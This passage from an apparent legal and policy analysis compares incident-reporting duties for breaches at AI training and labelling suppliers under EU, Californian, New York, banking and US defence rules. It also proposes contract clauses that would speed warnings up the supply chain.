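Only the fourth can happen without anyone having suffered harm, and it concerns the model's behaviour, not a break-in.

SB 53 gives suppliers no duty to report, though they may use the state's reporting channel, which is open to the public. But a supplier could conceivably count as a frontier developer. The definition covers a company that "has trained" a frontier model as well as one that "initiated the training", so if a customer ordered a very large model and a supplier ran the whole job, both might qualify. A cloud company that only rents out the machines would have a good argument that it has not trained a model. The definition also depends on how much computing power the company itself used, which should exclude a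 firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. They can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to report an incident or to follow their own framework. A developer that promised in its framework to keep its weights encrypted, then let a supplier store them unencrypted, could therefore be penalized even if it had no theft to report. The law's whistleblower protections cover the developer's own employees who work on these risks, but not a supplier's staff.

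New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The developer must report an incident to a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, a much shorter limit than California's. Suppliers have no reporting duty here either. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

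The amendments narrowed when the theft of model weights counts as a safety incident. The first version counted a theft if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended version follows California in requiring death or injury. New York gained a fast deadline but dropped the definition that would have made the deadline most useful after a break-in at a supplier.

### One theft under all three laws

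Suppose a supplier is halfway through training a very large model for a developer that has signed the Code and sells earlier models in Europe, California and New York. On Monday 1 March 2027 the supplier confirms that an intruder has copied the weights saved so far. Nobody has been harmed. The supplier tells the developer on Friday 5 March.

The developer doesn't have to report the theft under California's or New York's law, because it has led to no death or injury. Under the Code, it should report to the AI Office by Wednesday 10 March. This conclusion isn't certain, for two reasons.

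A signatory would have a weak case for not reporting a serious incident on the ground that the model was still in training. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model does exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the Code commits signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and its preamble includes development before release in that lifecycle. Under the Commission's guidelines, the lifecycle begins at the start of the main training run. Recital 115 of the Act also refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use".

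The other difficulty, which is harder to dismiss, is that the theft of model weights may not count as a "serious incident". Where the Act defines a term, the Code says that the Act's definition prevails over other interpretations. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, and it is unclear whether the theft of a computer file is "serious harm to property". A lawyer could argue that a theft without victims isn't a serious incident, so the five-day limit never applies. But then the Code's explicit mention of stolen weights would have very little effect. The drafters plainly meant to cover them, and a sensible signatory would report the theft.

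None of these laws requires the supplier to tell anyone. If it had waited until June, the developer's five days would have started in June. The GDPR might require an earlier notice, but only if the model could repeat personal data from its training.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: largest general-purpose models | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Provider, sometimes deployer | Provider | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
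| To whom | National authority or AI Office | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| What counts | Death and other serious harm | The same, plus serious security breaches under the Code | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | Much as in California |
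| In force | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Supplier's duty | A written agreement, with no set rule on security notices | None | None | None |
| Must anyone report the stolen, unfinished weights? | No | Probably the developer, within 5 days | No | No |

### Should suppliers have duties of their own?

There are good reasons to make only the developer report to the authorities. The authorities need to know how dangerous a stolen model is, and the supplier may not know. A firm that stores encrypted files for many customers, for example, can't tell whether they include a partly trained frontier model. If both companies had to report, the AI Office might receive two conflicting accounts of the same theft. It would also find it easier to fine a large developer with an office in Dublin than a small labelling firm in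 Nairobi. Finally, a developer that must answer for its suppliers has a reason to choose them carefully.

But the developer's time limit starts only when the developer knows about the incident. A supplier that stays silent for three months delays the report by three months, without either company breaking an AI law. A developer might even prefer not to ask its suppliers many questions. Ireland's data protection regulator discouraged this by deciding that Twitter should have known of its breach earlier than it did, but it is uncertain whether the AI Office would reason the same way. A large developer can require prompt notice in its contracts, but a start-up that is one of Fireworks's 10,000 customers probably has to accept the standard terms, even though it needs to know about a theft just as much.

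The GDPR avoids most of this problem by requiring the supplier to tell its customer and leaving the customer to tell the regulator. Lawmakers could extend this arrangement to model weights, training data and labelling instructions. The supplier would tell the customer about any confirmed copying or alteration of its files, without having to judge how dangerous the model was. The extra cost should be modest for a supplier that already handles personal data, since it already needs to be able to identify which customers a break-in affected. The rule would not help with thefts the supplier hadn't noticed. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a subcontractor should warn the developer directly or only the supplier that hired it, which the GDPR leaves unclear.

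## Bank and defence rules that reach subcontractors

European bank law and American defence contracts set different rules for whom a subcontractor should warn. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, relies on contracts between each company and the next, so a warning passes up the chain one company at a time. The US Department of Defense uses a contract clause that requires every firm handling certain military information to report a break-in directly to the department. Both can cover outsourced AI training and labelling, though neither was written with AI in mind.

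### A bank's fraud model

Suppose a bank in Lisbon wants a model that stops fraudulent card payments. It sends three years of transactions to a supplier, which trains the model on machines rented from a cloud company. The supplier also hires a small firm of former fraud investigators to label suspicious payments. The bank is the developer in this chain.

DORA covers "ICT services", meaning digital and data services that a firm provides through computer systems on an ongoing basis. Retraining the model every month would count. Labelling probably counts too if it is ongoing, but a single three-week job might not.

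The strictest rules apply when a service supports a "critical or important function", one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The bank itself decides whether a service meets this test. Fraud screening is hard to call unimportant, and someone who tampered with the model's training could make the screening fail by teaching the model to approve payments to certain accounts. The bank might argue that training is less critical than running the model, since last month's version would still work if training stopped, but that argument doesn't account for tampering.

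Every contract for an ICT service must state whether the supplier may subcontract important work and where it will process the data. The supplier must also promise to help the bank during an incident, free or at a price agreed beforehand. For important functions, the contract must also include rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and require the supplier to report any development that might materially affect its ability to provide the service as agreed.

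Theft of a model may not meet that last description, because the supplier can still deliver the model on time after a thief has copied it. As under the GDPR, the bank might have no right to be told about stolen weights unless its contract covered theft. The bank would badly want to know, because a criminal with the weights could test payments against the model until one got through.

DORA also requires the bank to keep a register of its contracts for ICT services and make it available to supervisors. For important functions, the register includes the subcontractors that "effectively underpin" the service. The cloud company belongs in the register because training stops without it. The labelling firm may not need to be listed if the supplier could easily manage without it, even though its staff see customers' payments and decide what the model learns. In November 2025 European supervisors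 used these registers to designate 19 technology providers as critical to the financial sector, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None of the 19 specialises in training models or labelling data.

### What the subcontracting rules add

Before a bank lets a supplier subcontract work that supports an important function, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* requires the bank to check that the supplier can identify all the subcontractors and has the staff and skills to monitor them. The bank must also consider how long the subcontracting chain is, where the subcontractors are, and what data they will receive.

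The bank's contract with the supplier must then require the supplier to bind each subcontractor by contract to meet stated security standards and to give the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the supplier gives. The supplier's contract with each subcontractor must also spell out the subcontractor's reporting duties towards the supplier "and where agreed, towards the financial entity". The cloud company must therefore have some duty to report to the supplier, but it reports directly to the bank only if the companies agree to it. The regulation sets no time limit for either report.

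The supplier must also tell the bank about any material change of subcontractors early enough for the bank to assess the risk, and may make the change only if the bank approves or does not object within the notice period. If the supplier goes ahead despite an objection, the bank may end the contract. Under these rules, a bank among Fireworks's customers could have learned the name of the unidentified cloud company if the company's machines supported an important function. Fireworks might have argued that they did not, because it used them for research and development.

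According to Bauer Group's *RTS (EU) 2025/532*, the Commission rejected a stricter draft in January 2025 because its article on monitoring the subcontracting chain went beyond what DORA allowed the regulation to cover. The final version leaves most day-to-day monitoring to the supplier, although the bank remains responsible to its supervisor. This is probably realistic for a bank with hundreds of suppliers, but the bank then relies largely on the supplier for information about the labelling firm.

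### How quickly the supervisor hears

A bank must send its supervisor a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It then has 72 hours to send an intermediate report and a further month for the final one. Suppose an intruder reaches the training machines and alters the fraud model that the bank is already using:

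| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Monday, 09:00 | The cloud company confirms the intrusion |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | The cloud company tells the supplier |
| Thursday, 15:00 | The supplier tells the bank, and the bank's 24 hours begin |
| Thursday, 20:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major, and its four hours begin |
| Thursday, midnight | The bank sends its first notification, just in time |
| Sunday, midnight | The intermediate report is due |
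| A month after the intermediate report | The final report is due |

The supervisor learns of the intrusion 87 hours after the cloud company confirmed it, and the bank took only nine of those hours. DORA gives the bank one of the shortest reporting deadlines in European law, but the supplier and the cloud company took the other 78 hours without missing any deadline in DORA itself. The bank could have prevented this delay only if its contract had set the supplier a reporting deadline in hours and required the supplier to set one for the cloud company.

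The bank might not have to report the incident if the intruder had altered a model that was still in training. An incident generally counts as major only if it affects critical services and also meets further tests, such as the number of customers affected or malicious access that may lead to data loss. The bank could argue that no critical service was affected because its old model had worked throughout. It could still voluntarily report a significant threat to the supervisor, which would be wise if the supplier also trained models for other banks.

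### When many banks share a supplier

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates an attack that compromises an AI supplier serving many banks. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells software for detecting financial crime. The 60 suppliers and 220 banks are invented, and the largest supplier serves 194 of the banks. In the simulation, a compromised supplier disrupts the banks it serves, and badly disrupted banks pass losses to other banks that have lent to them.

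When the attack started with one of the most critical suppliers, it disrupted 128 banks at its peak and caused average losses of $1.6 trillion. When suppliers took twice as long to repair their systems, average losses rose by about 45 per cent to $2.3 trillion. Compromising ten randomly chosen minor suppliers at once disrupted about 27 banks and caused almost no losses.

Leytes warns against reading any of these figures as forecasts for real institutions, and the dollar amounts deserve no weight. The figures depend heavily on the model's assumption that a compromised supplier has a 10 per cent chance per step of infecting each other supplier that shares a bank with it. The average supplier shares banks with about 41 others, so one compromise quickly leads to dozens. Real attacks sometimes spread between suppliers, but the one on LiteLLM did so through shared software rather than a shared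 customer. The simulation also treats stolen data, a poisoned model and a service outage alike, and it has no step in which a supplier warns a bank, so it cannot show how much an earlier warning would save.

It does show how a compromise at one supplier that many banks depend on can do more damage than several compromises at small suppliers, and how the damage grows while the fault remains. A supervisor could use DORA's registers to find such suppliers in the real system, but only if the registers list the firms that train banks' models. That depends on each bank deciding that the training supports an important function.

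### The NIS2 directive and a Portuguese pulp mill

The NIS2 directive covers companies in listed sectors, including energy, health and cloud computing. Banks follow DORA's reporting rules instead, but the cloud company in the example would come under NIS2. After becoming aware of a significant incident, it would have to send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after the fuller notification. The authorities could therefore hear about the intrusion on Tuesday morning, two days before the bank does.

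The cloud company must also, where appropriate, tell its customers about a significant incident that is likely to harm the service they receive. Its customer is the supplier, not the bank, and the theft of copied files may not harm the service. The supplier comes under NIS2 only if it fits a listed category, such as managed IT services. The labelling firm would generally fall outside the directive. Companies covered by the directive must manage the security of their relationships with their "direct suppliers", so the duty does not extend to those suppliers' subcontractors.

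Companies have also had trouble working out what the directive requires of them. *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (Galvão, Coelho and Campos, 2026) describes an effort with Celbi, a large Portuguese pulp mill, to turn the directive into practical tasks. The researchers narrowed the text down to 29 introductory recitals and 18 references to articles that might concern the mill. Some passages only advised governments to encourage a practice, and the researchers had to guess which of these might later become obligations. For a single topic, such as writing secure software, they found several overlapping guides from different bodies.

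The mill rated secure software development as a high priority, mapping supplier rules as medium and mapping reporting duties as low. The project produced reference tables for staff to consult when reviewing their procedures. But Galvão and colleagues collected no before-and-after data, so it is unknown whether the mill now detects or reports incidents any better. The mill was also a single site with its own IT and legal departments, and a model-training start-up with 30 employees would presumably find the same work harder.

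### The 72-hour clause in US defence contracts

DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in the American rulebook for defence purchasing, gives a contractor 72 hours from discovering a cyber incident to report it to the Department of Defense (*Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, 2024). The contractor must include the clause, changing only the names of the parties, in any subcontract that involves information the clause protects, and each subcontractor must do the same with the firms it hires. A reorganisation of the rulebook this year left the clause unchanged, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*.

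The definition of an incident includes actions through computer networks that have a "potentially adverse effect" on a system or its information, so a firm cannot wait for the reasonable certainty that starts the GDPR's deadlines. But the reference to networks leaves a gap for AI work. The definition arguably covers a dishonest labeller who enters false labels on an online platform, though probably not one who photographs the screen with a phone.

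The clause protects "covered defense information", which is unclassified information that laws or government policies require firms to protect. Information qualifies only if the department provides it for a contract, or a firm creates, collects or uses it in carrying one out. This includes controlled technical information with a military or space use. The clause also applies to incidents that affect a contractor's ability to provide support that the contract designates as operationally critical, such as military transport.

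Suppose a defence contractor is building a model that finds cracks in helicopter blades. It hires a training firm, which hires a labelling firm to mark the cracks in maintenance photographs. The clause would probably apply as follows:

| Material | Covered? |
| --- | --- |
| Maintenance photographs that the department has marked as controlled | Yes |
| Labels showing where the blades tend to crack | Probably, as technical information developed for the contract |
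| Weights of the finished model | Probably, if the department restricts who may have them; the clause mentions software and data sets but not weights |
| Public photographs used in earlier training | No |
| Instructions for labelling a chatbot that the same firm makes for the public | No |

So a firm could lose two customers' files in the same break-in and have to report only the loss of the helicopter photographs. The chatbot's developer would have to rely on its own contract to be told about its files.

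### A report number for the firm above

If the labelling firm discovers a break-in on Monday at 10:00, it must report it to the department by Thursday at 10:00. It does not need to check whether the training firm has told the contractor, and a slow company in the middle cannot delay the report. The department may also recognise that the same intruder has broken into several contractors, which no contractor could see alone.

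The firms above the labelling firm get much less information. The labelling firm must give the main contractor, or the next firm up, the number that the department assigned to the report, "as soon as practicable". The clause does not require it to say what happened, or the training firm to pass the number on. The contractor might learn only that a report exists, or nothing at all, and keep training on altered labels even though the department has a full description of the attack.

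The subcontractor presumably sends only a number because an incident report can reveal its weaknesses and its other customers. The clause does let the department share information with organisations whose missions an incident may affect, but that leaves the decision to an official who may not know that the contractor is about to retrain its model. A contractor that receives the number at least knows to ask the subcontractor about the incident.

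These are the duties of a subcontractor that finds a break-in:

| | DORA | NIS2 | US defence clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the authorities | No duty under DORA itself | Within 24 and 72 hours, if it is in a listed sector and the incident is significant | Within 72 hours |
| Tells the firm that hired it | As the contract provides, with no set time | Where appropriate, if the service is likely to suffer | The report number, as soon as practicable |
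| Tells the developer at the top | Only if the companies agree | No, unless the developer is its customer | No, unless the developer hired it or the report number goes straight to the main contractor |

The defence clause also requires a firm to keep copies of the affected systems and its monitoring records for at least 90 days after reporting, so that the department can examine them. If a contractor stores protected information with an outside cloud company, it must ensure that the company follows the same rules on reporting and preserving evidence.

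A firm needs a department-approved digital certificate to file a report. A small labelling firm that applies for one only after finding an intruder will spend part of its 72 hours getting it, which could delay the report.

### Extending the rules to AI

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Department of Defense to write security rules for the AI it buys. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) calls for a framework that covers data poisoning, tampering, theft of systems and data, and procedures for reporting incidents. The framework expressly includes model weights and the data used to develop a model, so it could fill the gaps in the helicopter example.

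The section requires the department to bind companies by changing its purchasing rules. The new rules would apply to a "covered entity", defined as a firm that has an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. A labelling firm two levels down has no such agreement. The department would need to add a flow-down clause to reach it, but the section does not explicitly require one. The section also directs the department to tailor the rules to each task and to weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development, which might discourage it from imposing heavy duties on labellers.

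Congress set a mid-June 2026 deadline for a progress report on the framework, but no deadline for the framework itself. The Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, revised its purchasing rules on information security in July. That revision, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), does not include section 1513 in its list of the laws and orders it implements. Until the department changes its contracts, section 1513 does not require any supplier to report anything.

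Two further proposals appeared in 2026. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would define AI incidents far more broadly than the existing clause. Its definition covers stolen weights, altered training data, and a compromise anywhere in the supply chain that could reasonably affect a model provided to the department. It also covers credible evidence of an attempt to steal weights, which would include some alerts. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee in June. A House subcommittee's draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents within the department, including those that arise during development and procurement.

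In 2026, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that much of the government uses, proposed its own AI clause for civilian agencies. While it is only a proposal, it creates no duty to report, and if adopted it would bind only firms whose contracts include it.

### Do such rules work?

It is difficult to measure whether subcontractors report on time, because incidents they never report don't appear in the count. There is better evidence on whether they follow the security rules that accompany the reporting duty. The defence clause requires most contractors to meet NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 requirements. For years the department largely relied on firms to assess themselves.

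MORSE, a Massachusetts defence contractor, gave itself a score of 104 out of a possible 110. A consultant later put the score at minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct it. MORSE had also used an outside email host without ensuring that the host followed the clause's rules on reporting incidents. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. One case cannot show how common such inflated scores are, but Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, describes two industry surveys that found a similar mismatch between confidence and proof. The companies behind the surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell compliance products and services, so they have an interest in finding such a mismatch.

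The department's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would check many contractors. Phase II, due to begin on 10 November 2026, would have made these checks much more common, but the department suspended it in July. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" that it says were forcing innovative companies out of defence work. Self-assessments and some government checks continue, and contractors and subcontractors must still follow the 72-hour clause. The suspension also complicates section 1513, which requires the department to build its AI framework on existing schemes such as CMMC where feasible.

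GovCon Wire quotes the head of the Small Business Administration as saying that CMMC affects more than 100,000 small businesses and that compliance can cost nearly $600,000. That figure is the top of the range and comes from an official who supported the suspension. Many firms would pay far less, but a labelling firm with a dozen employees could not recover even a tenth of that sum from a short contract. It would turn the work down, and the contractor would have to use a larger supplier that serves many others. The rules could then further concentrate the work among large suppliers, where a single break-in can affect many customers.

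Contractors' reactions suggest that the complaint is widespread. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause. However, these firms chose to respond, and firms seldom ask for more inspections. Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer at the department who helped to create the scheme, opposes loosening the standard now in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in late October.

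The objection is much stronger against certification than against reporting. Meeting 110 security requirements and paying an assessor is expensive whether or not anything goes wrong. Reporting costs little until there is an incident, apart from getting the certificate needed to report and being able to preserve the records. The defence clause makes firms accept both, because a contractor must pass it down unaltered. A rule for AI work could separate them. A dozen labellers who work only on the main contractor's secure platform, with no copies on their own machines, would need far fewer safeguards than a firm that stores the photographs, but they could still be required to report a stolen password the same day.

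## Supplier contracts: what they require, and how to make them reach subcontractors

A developer can use a contract to require a supplier to report a stolen password the same day, even if no law does. The contract can also cover what most laws leave out, such as model weights, labelling instructions and unconfirmed alerts. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish the security terms they expect suppliers to accept, though a large supplier may negotiate different ones. The contracts that Mercor, Scale AI and Fireworks signed with their customers are private.

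### What three developers ask of their suppliers

OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) apply to firms that provide it with goods, services or software. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) are stricter and apply to firms such as consultancies that help OpenAI's customers use its models. Google's *Information Protection Addendum* (2024) covers suppliers that handle its personal or confidential information. Microsoft (2026) has a similar document, its *Supplier Data Protection Requirements*. The main terms are these:

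| | OpenAI: suppliers in general | OpenAI: professional services | Google | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the supplier must report | Unauthorised access to, use of, or changes to any OpenAI data | The same for confidential data, and any compromise of systems used for the work | Misuse, loss or theft of personal or confidential information | Breaches affecting personal or confidential data, and weaknesses in how the supplier handles it |
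| Is suspicion enough? | Yes | Yes, if reasonable | No, it takes a "reasonable degree of certainty" | Not stated, but a weakness counts even without a theft |
| Time limit | 48 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | As the contract or privacy law requires, or as soon as possible, whichever is earliest |
| Subcontractors | Safeguards at least as strict | Prior written approval; equal safeguards | Prior written approval if they handle protected information; same duties | Advance notice; equal protection |
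| Logs | On request; intrusion logs kept for a year | On request; security logs kept for a year | Access logs kept for 90 days | Change and patch records for the past 90 days, on request |
| Checks | Yearly independent audit; OpenAI may inspect until a year after the contract ends | Periodic independent audit; the same right to inspect | Google may audit once a year | Yearly statement of compliance |

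All of these terms cover confidential business information, so a supplier would have to report the theft of labelling instructions. Neither the GDPR nor California's breach law requires this. It is less clear whether the terms cover model weights. OpenAI's general terms protect information that a supplier has "received or collected", which may not include weights the supplier produced by training a model. Its professional services terms mention weights only in the definition of data belonging to OpenAI's customers.

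Google requires a supplier to report within 72 hours of becoming reasonably certain that an incident has occurred, even if the supplier does not yet know the extent of the damage. Europe's data protection regulators use the same test of certainty. Microsoft's terms count a weakness as an incident in itself, which an English version from Microsoft (2024) calls a "security vulnerability related to Supplier's handling" of the data. Scale AI's documents were open to anyone with the link, which would have counted as an incident under Microsoft's wording, but under Google's, Scale could have argued that it was not reasonably certain any outsider had read them.

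OpenAI's Supplier Code of Conduct (2026), updated in October, also requires suppliers to report compromised models, material vulnerabilities and unauthorised subcontractors within 48 hours. The code defines "suppliers" to include subcontractors. Taken literally, this means a staffing firm two levels down would have to report to OpenAI directly, but a firm that has never signed or seen the code is unlikely to do so.

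### What the same companies promise as suppliers

All three companies also sell services to other businesses, and some of their promises to customers are weaker than what they ask of suppliers. For its support and professional services, Microsoft says its notification process begins "when we declare that a personal data breach has occurred". It makes that declaration once it has all the pertinent information, a condition it would probably not accept from a labelling firm.

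In customer terms dated November 2024, OpenAI promised contracts designed to hold its subcontractors to "reasonable and appropriate safeguards". That standard is looser than the one OpenAI's suppliers must impose on their own subcontractors. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) gave customers 15 days' notice of a new subcontractor, while OpenAI (2023) asked suppliers for 30 days' notice.

In one of its data addenda, Google requires a customer that handles data for another company to forward Google's incident notices to that company "promptly and without undue delay". In the health-chatbot chain, a clause like this would oblige the labelling supplier to pass on the cloud company's warning, though it sets no limit in hours.

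A labelling supplier that promises a developer notice within 48 hours may store the files with a cloud company that has promised much less. A cloud company with thousands of customers has a fair reason to use one procedure for all of them, but the supplier can then keep its own promise and still warn the developer weeks after the cloud company first suspected a problem.

### The Mixpanel delay

OpenAI had updated its general terms less than five months before a break-in at Mixpanel, a supplier that measured how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. Mixpanel did no training work. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had exported a dataset. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November it gave OpenAI the affected data, which included names, email addresses and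 approximate locations. OpenAI announced the incident the next day and stopped using Mixpanel.

Mixpanel took 16 days to hand over the data. OpenAI does not say when Mixpanel first warned it, so the warning may have come within 48 hours. Under OpenAI's terms, the first notice should include all available details where possible, but there is no deadline for supplying the affected files. OpenAI needed those files to work out whom to tell, as Notion did after the Fireworks break-in. A contract could require the supplier to hand over the affected files, or a list of them, within five days of the first notice, or explain in writing why it can't.

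### Adding up the clocks

When a warning passes from one firm to the next, the developer may have to wait this long:

total time = D + I + C1 + C2 + … + Cn

D is the time until a firm in the chain notices the event. I is the time that firm spends investigating before its reporting period starts. Each C is the time one firm has to tell the next, and n is the number of firms that pass on the warning. If the firm that finds the problem writes directly to the developer, the total falls to D + I + C1.

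Suppose the cloud company in the health-chatbot chain keeps its backups with another firm, and that firm finds an intruder. It tells the cloud company, which tells the labelling supplier, which tells the developer. These are the longest waits once the first reporting period has started:

| Time allowed to each firm | Three firms in turn | Directly to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 hours | 9 days | 3 days |
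| 48 hours | 6 days | 2 days |
| 24 hours | 3 days | 1 day |

If three firms in a supply chain each have 72 hours to report an incident to the next firm up, the developer may not hear about it for nine days, even if every firm meets its deadline. If the files involved contain personal data, a regulator might still call that undue delay. Cutting each limit to 24 hours reduces the delay to three days. So does keeping the 72-hour limit but having each firm notify the developer directly as well. Doing both reduces it to one day.

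The table assumes that I is zero. If the backup firm's 72 hours start only when it is reasonably certain of an incident, and reaching that certainty takes three days, the total rises from nine days to twelve. Starting the 72 hours when the firm first suspects an incident removes those three extra days.

No reporting deadline shortens D. If a thief has been copying files for 60 days before anyone notices, better terms would cut the developer's wait from 69 days to 61. Some thefts also happen too fast for any of these limits to help. Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials on 6 October, so a 24-hour limit would have let it wait until 7 October to warn Uber, the day the intruder opened the licence files.

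### What to report, and when

A clause on scope might read:

> The supplier will report any loss of the developer's materials and any unauthorised access, copying or change, including by people who had permission to see them. The materials are model weights (finished or not), training data, labels, instructions, model answers and credentials, wherever they are stored, and any copies that the supplier's own software makes.

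Each part of this wording covers a case. Fireworks's customers lost "incomplete models", and the law probably did not require anyone to report the loss. The instructions that Mercor's customers wrote are trade secrets rather than personal data, and Mercor's monitoring software may have copied them from workers' screens. At iRobot, the people who posted the pictures were allowed to see them. "Change to" covers a dishonest nurse's grades. "Wherever anyone stores them" covers the theft of a key to the developer's own storage, a case in which Uber may have had no legal right to a warning.

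The clause on timing could be short:

> The supplier will send a first notice within 24 hours of any alert that involves these materials, unless it has found a harmless explanation by then.

The exception for explained alerts should spare the developer most of the false alarms that suppliers may warn about. Google's terms also exclude failed log-ins and other attacks that did no damage, and a developer could copy that exclusion. If a supplier gets 200 alerts a week, ten of them involve one developer's files, and its staff explain eight of those within a day, the developer would receive two messages.

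A harder objection is that a supplier's lawyers may advise it to say nothing until it is sure, because someone who sues it later could quote the message in court. The contract can state that a first notice admits no fault and does not by itself end the agreement. That would reassure a supplier like Mercor, though it would not bind outsiders such as the Uber driver who sued Fireworks. Even so, a supplier that withheld a warning for a week would probably look worse in court than one that sent it too soon.

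An early alert can also create reporting duties for the developer. Under the GDPR, the developer can briefly investigate an unconfirmed alert before the 72-hour reporting period begins. A developer of one of the largest models has less freedom to wait, because the EU's Code of Practice requires it to report once it reasonably suspects that the model was involved in a serious incident. Avoiding these duties is a poor reason to leave a stolen key working, though some lawyers might prefer not to know early.

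Payment clauses can also discourage reports. Google can require a supplier to pay for an outside security assessment after more than one incident in 90 days, if at least 15 of the supplier's staff work on Google's systems from the supplier's own site. This is understandable, since Fireworks had two incidents in 18 days, but it gives a supplier a reason not to report the second. The same terms also encourage reporting, by making suppliers pay Google's losses if they fail to report an incident. A developer could add to that encouragement by charging a supplier less, or nothing, for an incident it reported on time.

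### Getting the warning past the middle of the chain

The usual flow-down clause requires a supplier to give its subcontractors equally strict terms. Each firm then gets the full deadline, so two firms with 48 hours each can take four days. Google's addendum handles this better, perhaps by accident, because it defines "You", the supplier, to include the supplier's contractors. Read literally, this means the 72-hour deadline starts when a subcontractor discovers the incident. If the subcontractor says nothing for four days, the supplier has missed its deadline, which gives it a strong reason to choose subcontractors that report promptly.

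It is safer to state this outright and add direct notice:

> The supplier's time to give notice starts when it or any subcontractor has the alert. A subcontractor will send its notice to the supplier and the developer at the same time.

The subcontractor takes on this duty in its contract with the supplier. In many legal systems, that contract can give the developer a right to enforce the duty, even if the developer has not signed it. It should also require the subcontractor to include the clause unchanged in its own subcontracts, as US defence contractors must.

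By contrast, OpenAI's professional services terms require a consultancy working as its subcontractor to tell OpenAI about a security incident within 24 hours, but bar the consultancy from warning OpenAI's customer unless OpenAI directs it to or the law requires it. This prevents the customer from receiving two conflicting accounts, but also makes the customer wait for OpenAI. As a compromise, the subcontractor could send one short warning to everyone in the chain and leave all later messages to the supplier.

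Some suppliers and some developers will not want subcontractors to know who the developer is. The clause can still work if the subcontractor has a reporting address that uses a project number instead of the developer's name. An outside firm could run the mailbox and forward the messages.

When a supplier has competing customers, warning one might reveal another's secrets. OpenAI's 2023 terms sensibly allow a supplier to warn another customer after a break-in about that customer's own information, as long as the warning gives no details that identify OpenAI. Mercor could have sent such a message to each of its customers on the same day. The newer professional services terms have no such exception, but they do reduce the overlap, since people assigned to OpenAI's work may not do similar work for another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's approval.

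The contract should have a separate clause on security contacts. OpenAI and Google give suppliers a security mailbox, which keeps working when an employee leaves. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires each supplier to name a separate security contact, who signs off the security answers and may have to help during an incident. When personal information is involved, Google expects the supplier's contacts to be available day and night. The clause should list contacts on both sides and a telephone number as a second channel, in case an intruder controls the supplier's email. The client and supplier should send a test message twice a year. Twitter might have avoided its Irish fine if a drill had shown that staff could leave the data protection officer off a ticket.

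Finally, a developer cannot impose duties on a subcontractor it doesn't know about. Google requires written approval before a supplier hires a firm that would handle its protected information, and expects the supplier to publish a list of the firms it uses. Microsoft calls subcontracting "a high-risk factor" and counts freelancers as subcontractors, which would have included the gig workers in Venezuela who received iRobot's pictures. A developer cannot approve thousands of freelancers one by one, but it can approve the platform they work through, the countries they work in and the rules for their access. The approval clause should also cover firms that host a supplier's development machines, as Fireworks's unnamed cloud company did.

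### Logs, checks, cut-off and deletion

Logs help an investigation only if they are kept long enough. If a firm learned in November of a break-in that began in mid-July, like the earliest one Dragos found, Google's 90-day minimum would have let it delete the first weeks of evidence. OpenAI's one-year minimum would cover that case, but not the two years for which iRobot's pictures circulated. Google is more precise than OpenAI about what logs should contain. Each entry should show the user, the network address, the time, the action and the file. A developer could then see, for example, that someone had used a nurse's account to open 4,000 tasks overnight.

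Suppliers may object that their logs contain other customers' secrets. OpenAI requires suppliers to keep its data separate from other customers' data, which should let them extract one customer's log entries. If they can't, an independent investigator can read the full log and report only what concerns the developer. Microsoft also warns suppliers that an investigation may need access to their staff and hardware. A developer should also require suppliers, in the contract, to preserve affected machines, because a supplier rushing to restart its service can erase the evidence.

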